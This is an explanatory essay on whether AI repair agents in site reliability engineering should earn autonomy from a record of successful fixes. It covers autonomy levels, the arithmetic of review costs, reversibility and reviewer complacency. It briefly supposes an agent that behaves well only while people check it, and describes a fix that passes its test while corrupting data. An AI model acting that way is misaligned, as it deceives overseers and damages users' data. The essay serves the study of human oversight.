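# Should a record of successful automated fixes earn an AI system more autonomy?

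## What does it mean for an AI system to earn autonomy through its fixes?

An AI agent is a program, usually one that runs on a large language model, that can operate other software as well as produce text. Companies with large online services have begun to use agents for repairs. When something breaks, the agent reads the alerts and logs, looks for a cause, and then restarts a server, moves traffic away from a failing site or rewrites code. An automated fix is a change to a running system or its code that an AI agent proposes, and may carry out, to repair a fault. Much of this work is part of site reliability engineering (SRE), the discipline of keeping large services running, which Google began more than two decades ago. When Microsoft put its Azure SRE Agent on general sale in March 2026, it reported that more than 1,300 of these agents were working on its own services and that they had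 mitigated more than 35,000 incidents.

An AI agent's autonomy is what it may do without a person approving it first. Usually a person approves each fix before the agent carries it out, but many organisations plan to drop the approval for a kind of fix once it has gone well often enough. The agent has then earned autonomy. They base this decision on the agent's track record, which is the logged history of proposals, approvals, executions and checks for that kind of fix. Widening the agent's autonomy for one kind of fix is called a promotion, and narrowing it is called a demotion.

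### One fix, step by step

Microsoft's *Execute Mitigations*, a guide to the Azure agent, describes an imagined incident from alert to repair. At 3:47 a.m., a monitoring service reports high memory use on a live web application. The agent finds that memory use is at 94% and has been climbing since 1:30, sees no recent change to the software, and retrieves a note that a restart fixed a similar fault in January.

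The agent then proposes a fix by posting its recommendation to restart the application, together with the evidence for it. The engineer on call reviews the proposal, which means examining the fix before anything happens, and presses a button to approve or deny it. Azure reserves this decision for users with an administrator role. Once the engineer approves, the agent executes the fix by running the restart command. The final step is verification, which means checking that the fix worked and broke nothing. In the example, the agent does this too. It measures memory again, finds 42%, and marks the incident as resolved.

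Execution and verification are separate steps because a command can fail, or can run without fixing the problem. In an example from Google Cloud, an engineer authorises a restart that an agent proposed, and the restart fails. A log that ended at "approved and executed" would have shown the restart as a success.

For each action taken, Microsoft's agent logs five things:

- the agent and the account it acted under
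- the exact operation
- the time
- the diagnosis that led to the action
- the result, including the check afterwards

A track record also needs to include the proposals that people rejected, since a log of actions would omit them. Google Cloud's tool captures them by logging both what the AI proposed and what the human approved.

### The disk-cleanup agent

The arithmetic here uses an invented example, with invented numbers, of an AI agent that keeps servers from running out of storage. Old logs, temporary files and forgotten backups gradually fill a disk, and a full disk can take down a web server even when the rest of the machine looks healthy. The agent searches for old files that nothing seems to need and proposes to delete them.

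Over its trial period, the agent proposes 1,000 deletions. The reviewers reject 20 as harmful. For example, one file looks abandoned, but an accounting program reads it at the end of every quarter. The reviewers approve the other 980, and the agent carries them out. All of them pass verification, meaning that the space was freed and the services on the machine kept working.

The harmful-proposal rate is the share of proposals that would do harm if the agent executed them without review. In this record it is 20 in 1,000, or 2%, if the reviewers judged every case correctly. The failure rate is the probability that an executed fix does harm. Nobody observed a failure among the 980 executed deletions. Such a clean run limits how high the failure rate can plausibly be, but does not show that it is zero. The limit, called the confidence bound, is the highest failure rate still compatible with the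 record at a stated level of confidence, here 95%.

Deletion is a demanding test case for autonomy. Microsoft's agent never executes delete or remove commands, whatever permissions it holds, and sends the user to the Azure portal to delete resources by hand. Several posts on Microsoft's *azure sre agent* blog recommend similar caution. In a guide to web servers, the agent diagnoses a disk that is filling up and recommends a remedy, but the customer's team cleans up the files. A post on cloud spending warns that an unattached storage disk may be there for recovery, so an "orphan" finding is a reason to ask the owner, not permission to delete the disk.

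### Action class, blast radius and rollback

Before an organisation can say that a fix has succeeded 980 times, it has to decide which fixes count as the same. An action class is a set of fixes that it counts together. "Deleting old files" could be one class. So could "deleting temporary files older than 90 days on test servers", which is much narrower and would take longer to fill with examples. The choice matters because a promotion applies to the whole class. If 950 of the 980 deletions were temporary files and 30 were database backups, a promotion for "deleting old files" would give the system more autonomy to delete backups, based mostly on its record with temporary files.

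Blast radius is how much damage a single wrong action can do. A command that deletes a folder on one machine has a small blast radius, and the same command sent to every machine at once has a very large one. *AI in SRE*, a white paper by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues on Google's own practice, warns that an agent's speed and scale can make the blast radius of a mistake far larger than a human operator's, and can spread the damage faster. It therefore requires any tool that an agent uses to offer a dry run, which predicts the outcome and the blast radius before anything changes. Permissions also limit the damage. Microsoft lets customers confine its agent to a single resource, a group of resources or a whole subscription, and recommends subscription-wide access only for development and testing.

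Rollback means undoing an action and restoring the earlier state. An engineer can usually put a changed setting back. A server restart can't be undone, but the interruption passes within a minute or so. A deleted file can be restored only if somebody kept a copy. Even changes that look easy to reverse may not be. Papapanagiotou and colleagues point out that when dozens of code changes follow one another quickly, going back to the last good version can also remove bug fixes and security patches added since.

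### Autonomy as a matter of degree

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers design it to operate without user involvement. The paper treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a mediocre one can have a lot on simple, well-defined tasks. So an agent does not become more autonomous just by getting better at fixes. Someone has to give it more autonomy, and its track record is at most a reason to do so.

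Google's engineers grade autonomy in five levels, according to which parts of the work software does and which parts a person does.

| Level | Monitors | Investigates | Approves | Executes | Directs work over several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Software | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| L1, assisted | Software | Software | Person | Person | Person |
| L2, partial | Software | Software | Person | Software | Person |
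| L3, high | Software | Software | Software | Software | Person |
| L4, full | Software | Software | Software | Software | Software |

At L1, the agent offers a diagnosis and a person does the repair. At L2, the agent can do the repair once a person explicitly approves the plan. At L3, the agent detects the fault, chooses the fix and carries it out alone, often notifying the people responsible, but only in specific, well-defined cases. Novel situations that need several steps still go to a person. An L4 agent would handle those too, trying another fix when one fails and reversing its own actions when they make things worse.

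Only one cell of the table changes between L2 and L3, and it is the one that matters for earned autonomy. The software monitors, investigates and executes in the same way at both levels, but at L3 a person no longer has the chance to reject an action before it happens. In the invented example, that chance is what stopped the 20 bad deletions. Papapanagiotou and colleagues call the move from L2 to L3 a critical step and ask for substantially more rigour there than at the previous step. They also say L2 should be brief, serving first as a period for building people's trust in the safety controls and afterwards as a fallback when a safety check fails.

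### Where practice stands

Google's own agent for this work, AI Operator, is the first responder to production alerts, according to the white paper, which Devineni dates to 28 May 2026 in *Google Published Their AI SRE Blueprint*. It works at L2 for critical operations, where an engineer must accept its suggestion, and at L3 for minor incidents, where it acts alone. After each attempt, it waits for a set period to see whether the alert clears, and investigates again if it does not. It hands over to a person when it cannot find the cause. In *AI in SRE*, the announcement that accompanied the paper, Malesevic and Heiser write more cautiously that Google's agents mitigate problems autonomously "in some cases".

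AI Operator sends each request to a separate control program, Actus, rather than acting on the machinery directly. Actus rehearses the action, confirms that it answers an open incident and looks for conflicting actions. If the risk appears high, Actus immediately lowers the request from L3 to L2 and asks an engineer. Engineers also have a "red button" that pauses every agent action in progress or withdraws L3 permission everywhere.

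Microsoft's *Run modes* describes a simpler choice between a Review mode, in which the agent proposes an infrastructure change and waits for approval, and an Autonomous mode, in which it acts at once and reports afterwards. The mode determines only whether the agent must ask, while separate permissions determine which resources it can reach. *Run modes* recommends a short version of earned autonomy, in which customers start in Review, watch the recommendations for two to four weeks, and switch the patterns they consistently approve to Autonomous.

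Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents and makes it the default for the agent as a whole, but it lists Autonomous as the default for each incident response plan and scheduled task. A team that wants to approve every production fix should therefore check the setting on every plan. Customers can also use the settings in Microsoft's *Tool access policies* to allow a given tool, forbid it, or require confirmation each time, so an agent's autonomy can differ from one class of action to another.

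Later announcements from 2026 have left this arrangement in place. At its Ignite 2026 conference, Microsoft extended the agent to Amazon's and Google's clouds and kept run modes and approval policies as the controls on when the agent must ask for approval. A new version for Azure Container Apps, a service for hosting applications, can propose fixes but cannot make them. The data company Snowflake uses an agent to repair its own data pipelines. That agent takes under 16 minutes on average to get from a failure to a finished code change, and a person then decides whether to ship it.

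Some firms have gone further. *Decision models and the possibility of NoOps*, by the consultancy Thoughtworks, describes moving all the firm's triage agents in September 2026 to small, fast models that sort each request and either trigger an automatic repair or escalate it. People observe or help the system but no longer intervene in individual tasks. Thoughtworks calls this "no-human operations". This is the firm's account of its own practice, and the industry as a whole has not settled on this approach.

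### Competence, safety and the cost of review

A proposal to stop requiring approval for an AI system's fixes tends to treat three questions as one. Each question needs different evidence, but a long list of successes can seem to answer all three.

A track record bears most directly on the agent's competence, meaning whether it usually finds the real cause of a fault and chooses a fix that suits it. There is reason to doubt the competence of even current models. Palcuie (2026), a reliability engineer at the AI company Anthropic, says in the talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?* that they are superb at reading logs but still confuse correlation with causation when looking for the root cause of a fault.

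A competent agent can propose its usual fix at a time when that fix is unsafe. Papapanagiotou and colleagues give the example of draining a cell, which means taking one group of servers out of the pool that receives traffic. The risk may be low on an ordinary day, but the same action may be dangerous during a regional peak, when the remaining servers have little spare capacity. Similarly, the disk-cleanup agent can usually delete last month's access logs without harm, but not in a week when investigators need them to trace a break-in. Detecting these changes in risk requires a check of present conditions, such as the one Actus makes before each action, because a count of earlier successes can't reveal them.

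Whether review is still worth the time depends on the reviewers as much as on the agent. Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect line-by-line code review to end in fatigue and rubber-stamping once AI multiplies the volume of code by four or more. When Thoughtworks' agents began to answer low-risk requests first, the company had to ask whether its reviewers were still checking the output or simply approving it. In the disk-cleanup example, people reviewed 1,000 proposals to stop 20 harmful deletions, or fifty reviews for each one. That effort is well worth it if the file was the only copy of a customer's records, but not if it could be restored from backup in ten minutes.

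## Why would repeated success justify less review?

After 980 deletions without a failure, an engineer at the company that runs the disk-cleanup agent may well ask why anybody still has to approve them. The case for stopping has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The fixes in an action class are alike.
2. Because they are alike, success on some of them is evidence about the rest.
3. Reviewing a fix costs time and attention.
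4. If a bad fix goes through without review, people can catch the error afterwards and undo it.
5. So once enough fixes have succeeded, the organisation can review fewer of them.

Most of the difficulties with earned autonomy cast doubt on one of these premises. The fixes may not be alike, because next month's deletions may happen on servers that work differently from last month's. An agent may also behave well only while people are checking it, in which case its reviewed fixes would be poor evidence about its unreviewed ones. The inference from past to future success also needs a log that is correct and long enough. If a reviewer approves a harmful deletion and the check afterwards misses the damage, the log records a failure as a success. A short log is weak evidence about rare failures. If a rare failure is also severe, it may be impossible to undo, and then the premise about catching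 errors afterwards fails too. Few people dispute that review takes resources, but this doesn't settle how much a review is worth.

### Lower uncertainty and lower risk

An agent becomes safer with each successful fix only if something about the agent changes. Suppose that the disk-cleanup agent keeps the same model, instructions and tools throughout, and that one in 2,000 of its executed deletions does harm. After 980 clean deletions, its failure rate is still 1 in 2,000, and only the organisation's knowledge of that rate has changed.

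The rule of succession, a formula by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, uses an agent's record to calculate the probability that its next attempt will succeed. If the agent has succeeded on s of n attempts, and every success rate seemed equally likely beforehand, that probability is (s + 1) / (n + 2). It is 1/2 before the first deletion, 11/12 (about 92%) after 10 successful deletions, and 981/982 (about 99.9%) after 980. The probability rises although the agent stays the same, because it describes what an observer should expect given the evidence so far.

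*Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* (2017), on Michel Baudin's blog, applies the rule to a factory that has received 1,000 lots of 1,000 parts from one supplier and found three defective parts, each in a different lot. The next lot has a 99.6% probability of being free of defects, and each further clean lot raises that figure slightly. The calculation assumes that the supplier's performance stays the same.

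After ten deletions without a failure, an organisation still has to allow for a high failure rate, but after 980 it can rule out the worst rates and may reasonably relax its checks. Knowing this doesn't lower the failure rate, which falls only if somebody changes the system, for example by feeding corrections back to the agent, adding a test that blocks a known kind of mistake, or putting certain folders out of its reach.

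*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) describes a system that is supposed to improve in this way. When a person corrects an output, the system stores the request, the rejected version and the better one as a "preference pair". It then retrieves earlier pairs to steer the model's answers to new requests. Because this does not change the model, a correction can take effect within hours and the organisation can reverse it. The system also makes pairs automatically by comparing its own candidate answers, but gives these less weight (0.35 in the pilot, against 1.0 for a human correction). Once enough pairs have accumulated, the organisation can use them to retrain the model, with a quality check that rejects any update that makes the answers worse. Weber and Taneja do not say how many pairs are enough.

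Suppose a reviewer rejects the disk-cleanup agent's proposal to delete the file that the accounting program reads every quarter, and notes the reason. With such a memory, the agent might retrieve that correction the next time it finds a file that nobody has opened for two months, and look for quarterly jobs before proposing anything. If this works, the harmful-proposal rate drops below 2%, which uneventful deletions alone could not have achieved, however many there were.

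It is unknown whether storing corrections works. The pilot used 40 to 60 prompts in each condition, and one language model scored another's answers on six qualities, such as grounding and actionability. The average score rose from 0.717 to 0.957 after Weber and Taneja turned an expert's material into structured guides for the model. It fell to 0.930 when the requests moved to an unfamiliar topic, then recovered when the system began to merge several candidate answers. Neither comparison isolates the effect of stored corrections, and the paper gives no confidence intervals or failure rates.

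The argument from repetition is also complicated if the system learns. Each correction changes the agent slightly, so its earlier successes are weaker evidence of how it will perform now, even if the change was an improvement. Reviewers are the main source of these corrections, so an organisation that drops review because the agent has been improving loses much of what was improving it.

### When a review is worth its cost

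Agents can produce more work than people have the attention to review. GitLab, whose platform developers use to store, test and release code, describes a company where agents submitted code changes faster than people could review them, and where engineers put off reviews because each change felt unimportant. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, advises pausing an agent only for decisions where human judgement changes the outcome.

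A simple calculation shows where the balance lies. It needs five quantities:

- p, the harmful-proposal rate
- q, the share of harmful proposals that the reviewer catches
- L, the loss when a harmful fix goes through, including the cost of undoing it
- c, the cost of one review
- d, the cost of the delay while the fix waits for approval

Without review, the expected loss on each proposal is p × L. With review, the reviewer still misses some harmful proposals, so a loss of p × (1 − q) × L remains, and the organisation also pays c + d. Review therefore prevents an expected loss of p × q × L per proposal. Dropping it is cheaper when

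p × q × L < c + d.

The rule uses the harmful-proposal rate, because the clean run of 980 deletions reflects the reviewers' rejections as well as the agent's choices.

In the disk-cleanup record, p is 2%. Suppose the reviewers catch everything (q = 1), a review takes $10 of an engineer's time, and waiting costs nothing. The break-even loss is then $10 / 0.02, or $500, which is the cost of the fifty reviews needed to stop one harmful deletion. Now suppose the disk is nearly full and the wait for an engineer costs an average of $90 in slow or failed service. The total cost per proposal is then $100, and the break-even loss rises to $5,000.

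| What a harmful deletion costs | Loss prevented per review | If review costs $10 | If review and delay cost $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 (restore the file from backup) | $1 | Drop review | Drop review |
| $2,000 (rebuild the file from other records) | $40 | Keep review | Drop review |
| $100,000 (the only copy is gone) | $2,000 | Keep review | Keep review |

The same 1,000 proposals therefore support autonomy for files that somebody can restore but are evidence against it for irreplaceable files. A $10 review of the $100,000 file is worth doing until fewer than 1 in 10,000 proposals are harmful, and the agent's rate is 200 times that.

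Manufacturers have used a version of this rule for decades. The statistician W. Edwards Deming proposed that a factory should inspect every incoming part if the share of defective parts exceeds the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of repairing the damage from a defective one, and otherwise inspect none. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) retells two of his examples, in which low error rates led to opposite decisions. A television maker paid $0.30 to test each circuit, and a bad circuit cost $30 to fix, so the break-even defect rate was 1%. The actual rate was only 0.015%, so testing every circuit wasted nearly $18 per television. In a department store, an inspection cost $0.25 and a mistake cost $500 to correct later, so the break-even rate was 0.05%. The actual rate was 0.1%, so inspecting every transaction saved money.

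Deming limited the rule to processes in statistical control, meaning those whose defect rate is stable apart from chance. The same condition applies to AI agents, so even "no inspection" requires enough inspection to notice when the rate changes.

Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives an equivalent inequality for software that reads invoices and bank statements, allowing for errors that remain after human review. No single confidence threshold therefore suits every field on a page. Misreading a letter in a paragraph of text may do no harm, but reading 1,250.00 as 12,500.00 could lead to a wrong payment.

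The formula's inputs are hard to estimate. Michel Baudin's blog calls Deming's rule logically unimpeachable but points out that most of the cost of letting a defect through is damage to the company's reputation, which is hard to price. The loss from a deletion is similarly unclear until somebody knows what the file was for. The cost of a review also includes more than the reviewer's wages, because each review delays everything else in the reviewer's queue (*Queue & AI*, 2026).

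The catch rate q also changes. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models reviewers who become less reliable as requests pile up. In the disk-cleanup example, if tired reviewers catch only half of the harmful proposals, the loss at which a $10 review breaks even doubles to $1,000. By this calculation, worse review strengthens the case for dropping review, but it may be better to send reviewers fewer and more important cases.

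The all-or-nothing form of the rule assumes that each error causes damage independently of the others. If errors spread from one action to the next, reviewing only some of the actions can be the cheapest policy, according to Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. In their example, it is best to review about a fifth of the actions.

### The record, the action or a person

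Writers on agent oversight disagree about what should determine how much autonomy an agent gets. Some look mainly at the agent's record, others at the damage its actions could do, and others want people to stay in control however good the record is.

GitLab advises teams to choose a success rate in advance, measured over enough instances, and to give the agent more autonomy on a workflow step once it reaches that rate. From then on, the team has to explain at each regular review why the agent does not have more autonomy, rather than why it should. In *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents*, Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026) likewise want human involvement to shrink only with measurable improvement. They draw an analogy with driver-assistance systems, which took over parking and lane changes before anyone let a car drive alone.

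This approach has the advantage of replacing a feeling with a number that the team set before it knew the result. It also guards against the opposite mistake of keeping a checkpoint for years that nobody takes seriously. GitLab considers such a checkpoint worse than none because it creates confidence without scrutiny.

A success rate doesn't measure how much damage a failure causes. A 98% threshold treats deleting temporary files and deleting database backups alike, and once the burden of proof has shifted, an engineer who wants to keep approving backup deletions has to justify a caution that the success rate does not support. The company in GitLab's own example expanded AI autonomy based on evidence, but less than GitLab's rule would allow. An AI reviewer began with a few teams, caught problems that people had missed, and gradually became the first check on new code. When it flagged an issue,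 an agent attempted the repair before any person was involved, but a person still did the final validation.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, starts from the action. He sets the highest permissible autonomy for a security task by five criteria:

- how much harm a wrong action does
- whether and how quickly somebody can undo it
- whether the decision can wait for a person
- whether an independent check exists
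- whether an attacker can influence the inputs

Ghanem's criteria do not include the agent's history of success. Ghanem considers reversibility the most important criterion because it "converts an error into a cost". An agent may block a suspicious source of traffic by itself if the block expires automatically. It may disconnect a production server by itself only if there is a tested way to restore the server automatically; otherwise a person must approve.

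On this view, approving a dangerous action does not make it safe. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats reversibility as a property of the action, regardless of who authorises it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) concludes that, judged by its actions alone, a fully autonomous agent that can only read data is a lower risk than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. Practical guidance often takes the same approach. AWS sorts actions by impact and reversibility into those an agent performs alone, those it reports and those it must submit for approval. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) would leave low-risk, reversible actions to automated policy and send irreversible or novel ones to people.

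Such a rule works from the first day, before any record exists, and covers disasters too rare to appear in a log. But somebody must know which actions are reversible, and Waghmare and Sufi (2026) show in *Can You Undo It?* that this is harder than it sounds. They set three conditions for exact restoration: the earlier state was recorded in full, whoever is undoing the action has the authority to write that state back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the changed state. If the quarterly accounts went to a client while the file deleted by the disk-cleanup agent was missing, restoring the file would not correct the accounts.

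Waghmare and Sufi also tested recovery. They had an agent's tools edit a file, let a second writer change it in some trials, and then tried to undo the first edit. Restoring the saved copy brought back the original text but erased the second writer's work. A merge preserved both when the edits were in separate paragraphs, and handed the case back when they overlapped. People may also disagree about how reversible a tool's actions are. When one of the two researchers rated 148 tools with AI help, his ratings matched the project's draft ratings for only 75, and he rated most of the others as harder to undo. He was not an independent judge, so the comparison doesn't measure accuracy, but it suggests that calling an action "reversible" is a judgement that organisations need to check.

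Reversibility can't entirely replace the record either, because only a record can show how often an agent's proposals are harmful. If a harmful deletion costs $50 to reverse and a review costs $10, the review isn't worthwhile when 2% of proposals are harmful, since it prevents an expected loss of only $1. If half were harmful, each review would prevent an expected loss of $25, and the organisation should keep it.

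In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, argue for keeping people in control regardless of a system's record. They review the benefits and risks of agents at five levels of autonomy and conclude that risks to people grow as users give up more control. Their best example is a false alarm that they date to 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations. People then compared the different warning systems and found that there was no attack. A person who can check a separate source of information may catch an error unlike any earlier one, and a long period without incident beforehand would not have made that person less necessary.

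The inequality also favors reviewing missile warnings, since the possible loss is so large that review is worthwhile at almost any error rate. It favors deleting temporary files without review, and Mitchell and colleagues do not clearly object to that. They define "fully autonomous" systems as those that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints. They accept semi-autonomous systems, which keep some human control, as a better balance of risk and benefit. An agent that can only delete files from approved folders, using a command its developers supplied, is semi-autonomous even if nobody approves each deletion. Their objection applies more strongly to a repair agent that writes a patch and runs it on a live service, especially if nothing limits what the patch may do.

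Ghanem argues that people can keep control of a system without approving each action, as long as they decide what it is supposed to do, answer for the results and can stop it. An engineer could do this for the disk-cleanup agent by choosing which folders it may clean, taking responsibility for what it deletes and keeping the ability to switch it off, without approving any individual deletion.

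## Do approvals and passed checks show that the fixes were right?

The disk-cleanup agent's reviewers rejected 20 of its proposed deletions, which it would have carried out if it had been working alone. Its 980 verified deletions therefore can't show how it would perform without reviewers.

### What the reviewers contributed

Careful reviewers can keep a bad agent's record free of failures by blocking its harmful proposals. If 200 of an agent's 1,000 proposed deletions were harmful and reviewers caught all 200, the agent would finish its trial with 800 executed deletions and no failures.

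The best estimate of the disk-cleanup agent's failure rate without review is 2%, the share of its proposals that were harmful. The 95% confidence interval, which is the range of rates reasonably compatible with the record, runs from about 1.2% to 3.1%. At a rate of 2%, the company should expect about 20 harmful deletions in the next 1,000 without review, and the interval puts that expected number between about 12 and 31. The chance that the first 100 deletions would all be harmless is only 13% at the same 2% rate.

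The 20 rejections are the most informative entries in the log, because in each one the agent would have done harm. Amended proposals should be counted with the rejections. If a reviewer removes one folder from a list before approving the rest, the agent's original proposal was harmful, and this is lost if the log keeps only the amended version.

The interval of 1.2% to 3.1% accounts for chance but not for reviewers' mistakes. The true rate is below 2% if they rejected some harmless deletions out of caution, and above 2% if they approved some harmful ones. In the second case, the total number of harmful proposals is the 20 rejections divided by the share of harmful proposals that the reviewers catch.

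| Share of harmful proposals caught | Harmful proposals in 1,000 | Harmful deletions executed | Harmful-proposal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 0 | 2% |
| 80% | 25 | 5 | 2.5% |
| 50% | 40 | 20 | 4% |
| 20% | 100 | 80 | 10% |

Every row of the table is consistent with the record if verification missed the harmful deletions in the third column. To tell which row is correct, the company needs to know how carefully people reviewed the proposals and how much the later checks could detect.

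### What an approval is worth

PagerDuty, whose software alerts engineers to incidents, has tried to use approvals to measure an agent's reliability. An agent proposes changes to shared code in pull requests, which somebody reviews before merging. PagerDuty's *Before AI Ships Code, Show Me the Receipts* (2026) defines the "changeless approval rate" as the proportion of an agent's pull requests that a person approved without asking for revisions. The company calculates the rate separately for fifty groups of changes, sorted by kind of work and by how far the change reaches. These groups serve as its action classes.

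As PagerDuty itself points out, an approval counts the same toward the approval rate whether the change was excellent or nobody looked at it properly. The length and depth of the review offer some clues, and later corrections or incidents can show that an approval was a mistake, but the company considers none of these a perfect measure.

The people who approve the fixes are also unrepresentative. Engineers who adopt an agent early tend to believe in it, tolerate its mistakes and interpret doubtful results in its favour, so its record may look better than it would across the whole company. PagerDuty suggests periodically returning a group of changes to full human review and comparing the results. Even a real difference in approval rates is hard to interpret, because the agent's code may be easier to review without containing fewer errors, and only fewer errors would justify less review.

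Reviewers also stop approving or rejecting proposals once the agent no longer needs approval. If the company lets the disk-cleanup agent act without approval, it will lose the rejections that revealed the 2% rate of harmful proposals. That rate could then rise to 5%, and the only evidence left would be the checks after execution. PagerDuty plans to fill this gap by tracking signs of trouble after release, such as reverted changes and failed deployments, and by having people review a sample of the automatically merged changes. In July 2026 its system was still collecting data and made no merge decisions, so PagerDuty could not yet say whether a high rate of approval without changes predicts safe automatic merging.

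#### How often people approve without looking

Developers who read an agent's code carefully do not always review its actions as carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action, such as running a command or reading a file, without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents or worrying practices did so more often than the others. The survey cannot show why, but heavy users of agents may both encounter more incidents and face more approval prompts.

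The respondents described their own habits and were not a representative sample. Even so, the distinction matters for repairs to running systems, where the action is often the only thing to review. A command can delete data, as Wu and colleagues note, and leave no trace in the code that a careful reviewer reads later.

Approval rates in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also differ by what users are asked to approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the prompts that ask permission for a single action but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. The 97% rate alone does not prove that users are careless, since most of the actions may well be harmless.

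Anthropic tested whether people would refuse a dangerous command in a permission prompt. The 1,053 paid testers did coding work in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and fell to about 5% among testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

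Anthropic published these results to support its decision to replace most prompts with that classifier, and the testers' own systems were not at risk. An engineer responsible for a production server would probably be more careful, but we can't tell from the study how much more. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

The catch rate determines how much a single approval should reassure anyone. With p again as the harmful-proposal rate and q as the catch rate, suppose that reviewers approve every harmless proposal. The probability that an approved proposal is harmful is then

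p × (1 − q) / (1 − p × q).

If 2% of proposed fixes are harmful, a fix approved by a reviewer who catches 90% of harmful proposals has a 0.2% chance of being harmful. That chance is 1.7% if the reviewer catches 13.6% of them and 1.9% if the reviewer catches 5%. Approval from a reviewer tired enough to miss that many is very weak evidence that a fix is harmless.

#### Why attention fades

Psychologists studied this loss of attention in aviation decades before AI agents existed. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) tested 40 people in a flight simulator over four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions, and they had to notice any malfunction the routine missed. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of the malfunctions.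 For others, that share switched between low and high every ten minutes.

After about 20 minutes, the people whose routine had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures. When monitoring the system was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether the routine's reliability varied. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of such studies by Parasuraman and Manzey, likewise finds that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention.

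Both conditions are common in the review of automated fixes. An on-call engineer has other work, and the agent's proposals are of steady quality, nearly all of them good. An important difference is that the simulation's subjects had to spot failures unprompted, whereas a reviewer gets a request each time, which at least interrupts their other work. But Anthropic's testers also got a request every time, and most of them approved the dangerous one.

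A reviewer who gradually stops reading corrects fewer outputs, which can make the agent appear to improve. This is a problem for Weber and Taneja's system, which learns from stored corrections and promotes an agent on a skill when people correct few of its outputs and fewer than they did three evaluation periods earlier. Promotion is also subject to a person's authorisation and, where available, an automated quality score. Weber and Taneja acknowledge the problem and recommend monitoring how engaged the reviewers are.

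#### From approving to interrupting

People who manually approve fewer actions may still be paying as much attention. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that by 750 sessions the figure exceeded 40%. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions also became more common, rising from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent).

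Anthropic reads this as users changing strategy, from checking each step in advance to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The data are consistent with that, but they don't show whether users interrupted in time. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and in another 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some of the rise in automatic approval may also come from users changing a default setting that never suited them.

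*SWE-chat* (2026), a dataset from outside the company, reports similar rates of user objection. Claude Code users interrupted 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how they worked with the agent, and corrected or pushed back on the result after about 46% of prompts. Most of the disagreement came after the agent had finished its turn. A log that counts only answers to permission prompts would omit nearly all of this disagreement, so a fair track record has to include interruptions and later corrections as well as rejections.

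A developer can often object late to what a coding agent has done, because the code can usually be discarded. But deleting a folder takes seconds, so an engineer who watches the disk-cleanup agent and interrupts when something looks wrong will often be too late. Experience with interrupting coding agents is therefore weak evidence that monitoring can replace approval when an action is hard to undo.

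#### Weak review supports neither side

If reviewers are rubber-stamping fixes, their approvals aren't evidence that the agent is reliable. People who want to end review often argue that little would be lost because reviewers are rubber-stamping anyway. They may be right about the reviewers, but a company that accepts this argument can't also cite 980 approvals as a reason to promote the agent. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* adds that if approvals are a formality, the agent already has more autonomy than its settings indicate.

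The log does show what review achieved, whatever the catch rate. If the 20 rejections were correct, each prevented one harmful deletion, so ending review would add about 20 harmful deletions per 1,000 proposals. The total depends on the catch rate. If reviewers caught 80% of harmful proposals, ending review would raise the number of harmful deletions from 5 to 25. If they caught only 20%, it would rise from 80 to 100. In the second case, the company already has a serious problem that it has not noticed, and ending review would make it slightly worse.

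It may be better to replace the tired reviewer with a different check. A classifier that blocked 89% of 100 harmful deletions would let through 11, compared with the 80 that the reviewers miss in the example. But Anthropic's 89% figure applies to plainly dangerous commands. A command to delete a spreadsheet that looks forgotten isn't plainly dangerous unless the classifier also has information that the accounting program will need the file in three weeks.

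### How a fix can pass its checks and still be wrong

Verification may not catch the harmful fixes that reviewers miss, because a check tests only what somebody thought to measure. Suppose a website crashes whenever a customer's name contains an apostrophe. An agent stops the crashes by deleting apostrophes, which changes every O'Brien in the database to OBrien. The fix still passes its test, which submits the name O'Brien and looks only for a crash.

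A fix can also remove a symptom and leave the cause in place. In Microsoft's example of the overloaded web application, the agent chose a restart partly because one had worked in January. If the program has a slow memory leak, neither restart repaired the leak. Restarting was a sensible way to get the service working again, but it is little evidence of whether the agent can find root causes. A single unrepaired leak that needs a restart every week would add 52 verified successes a year to the agent's record.

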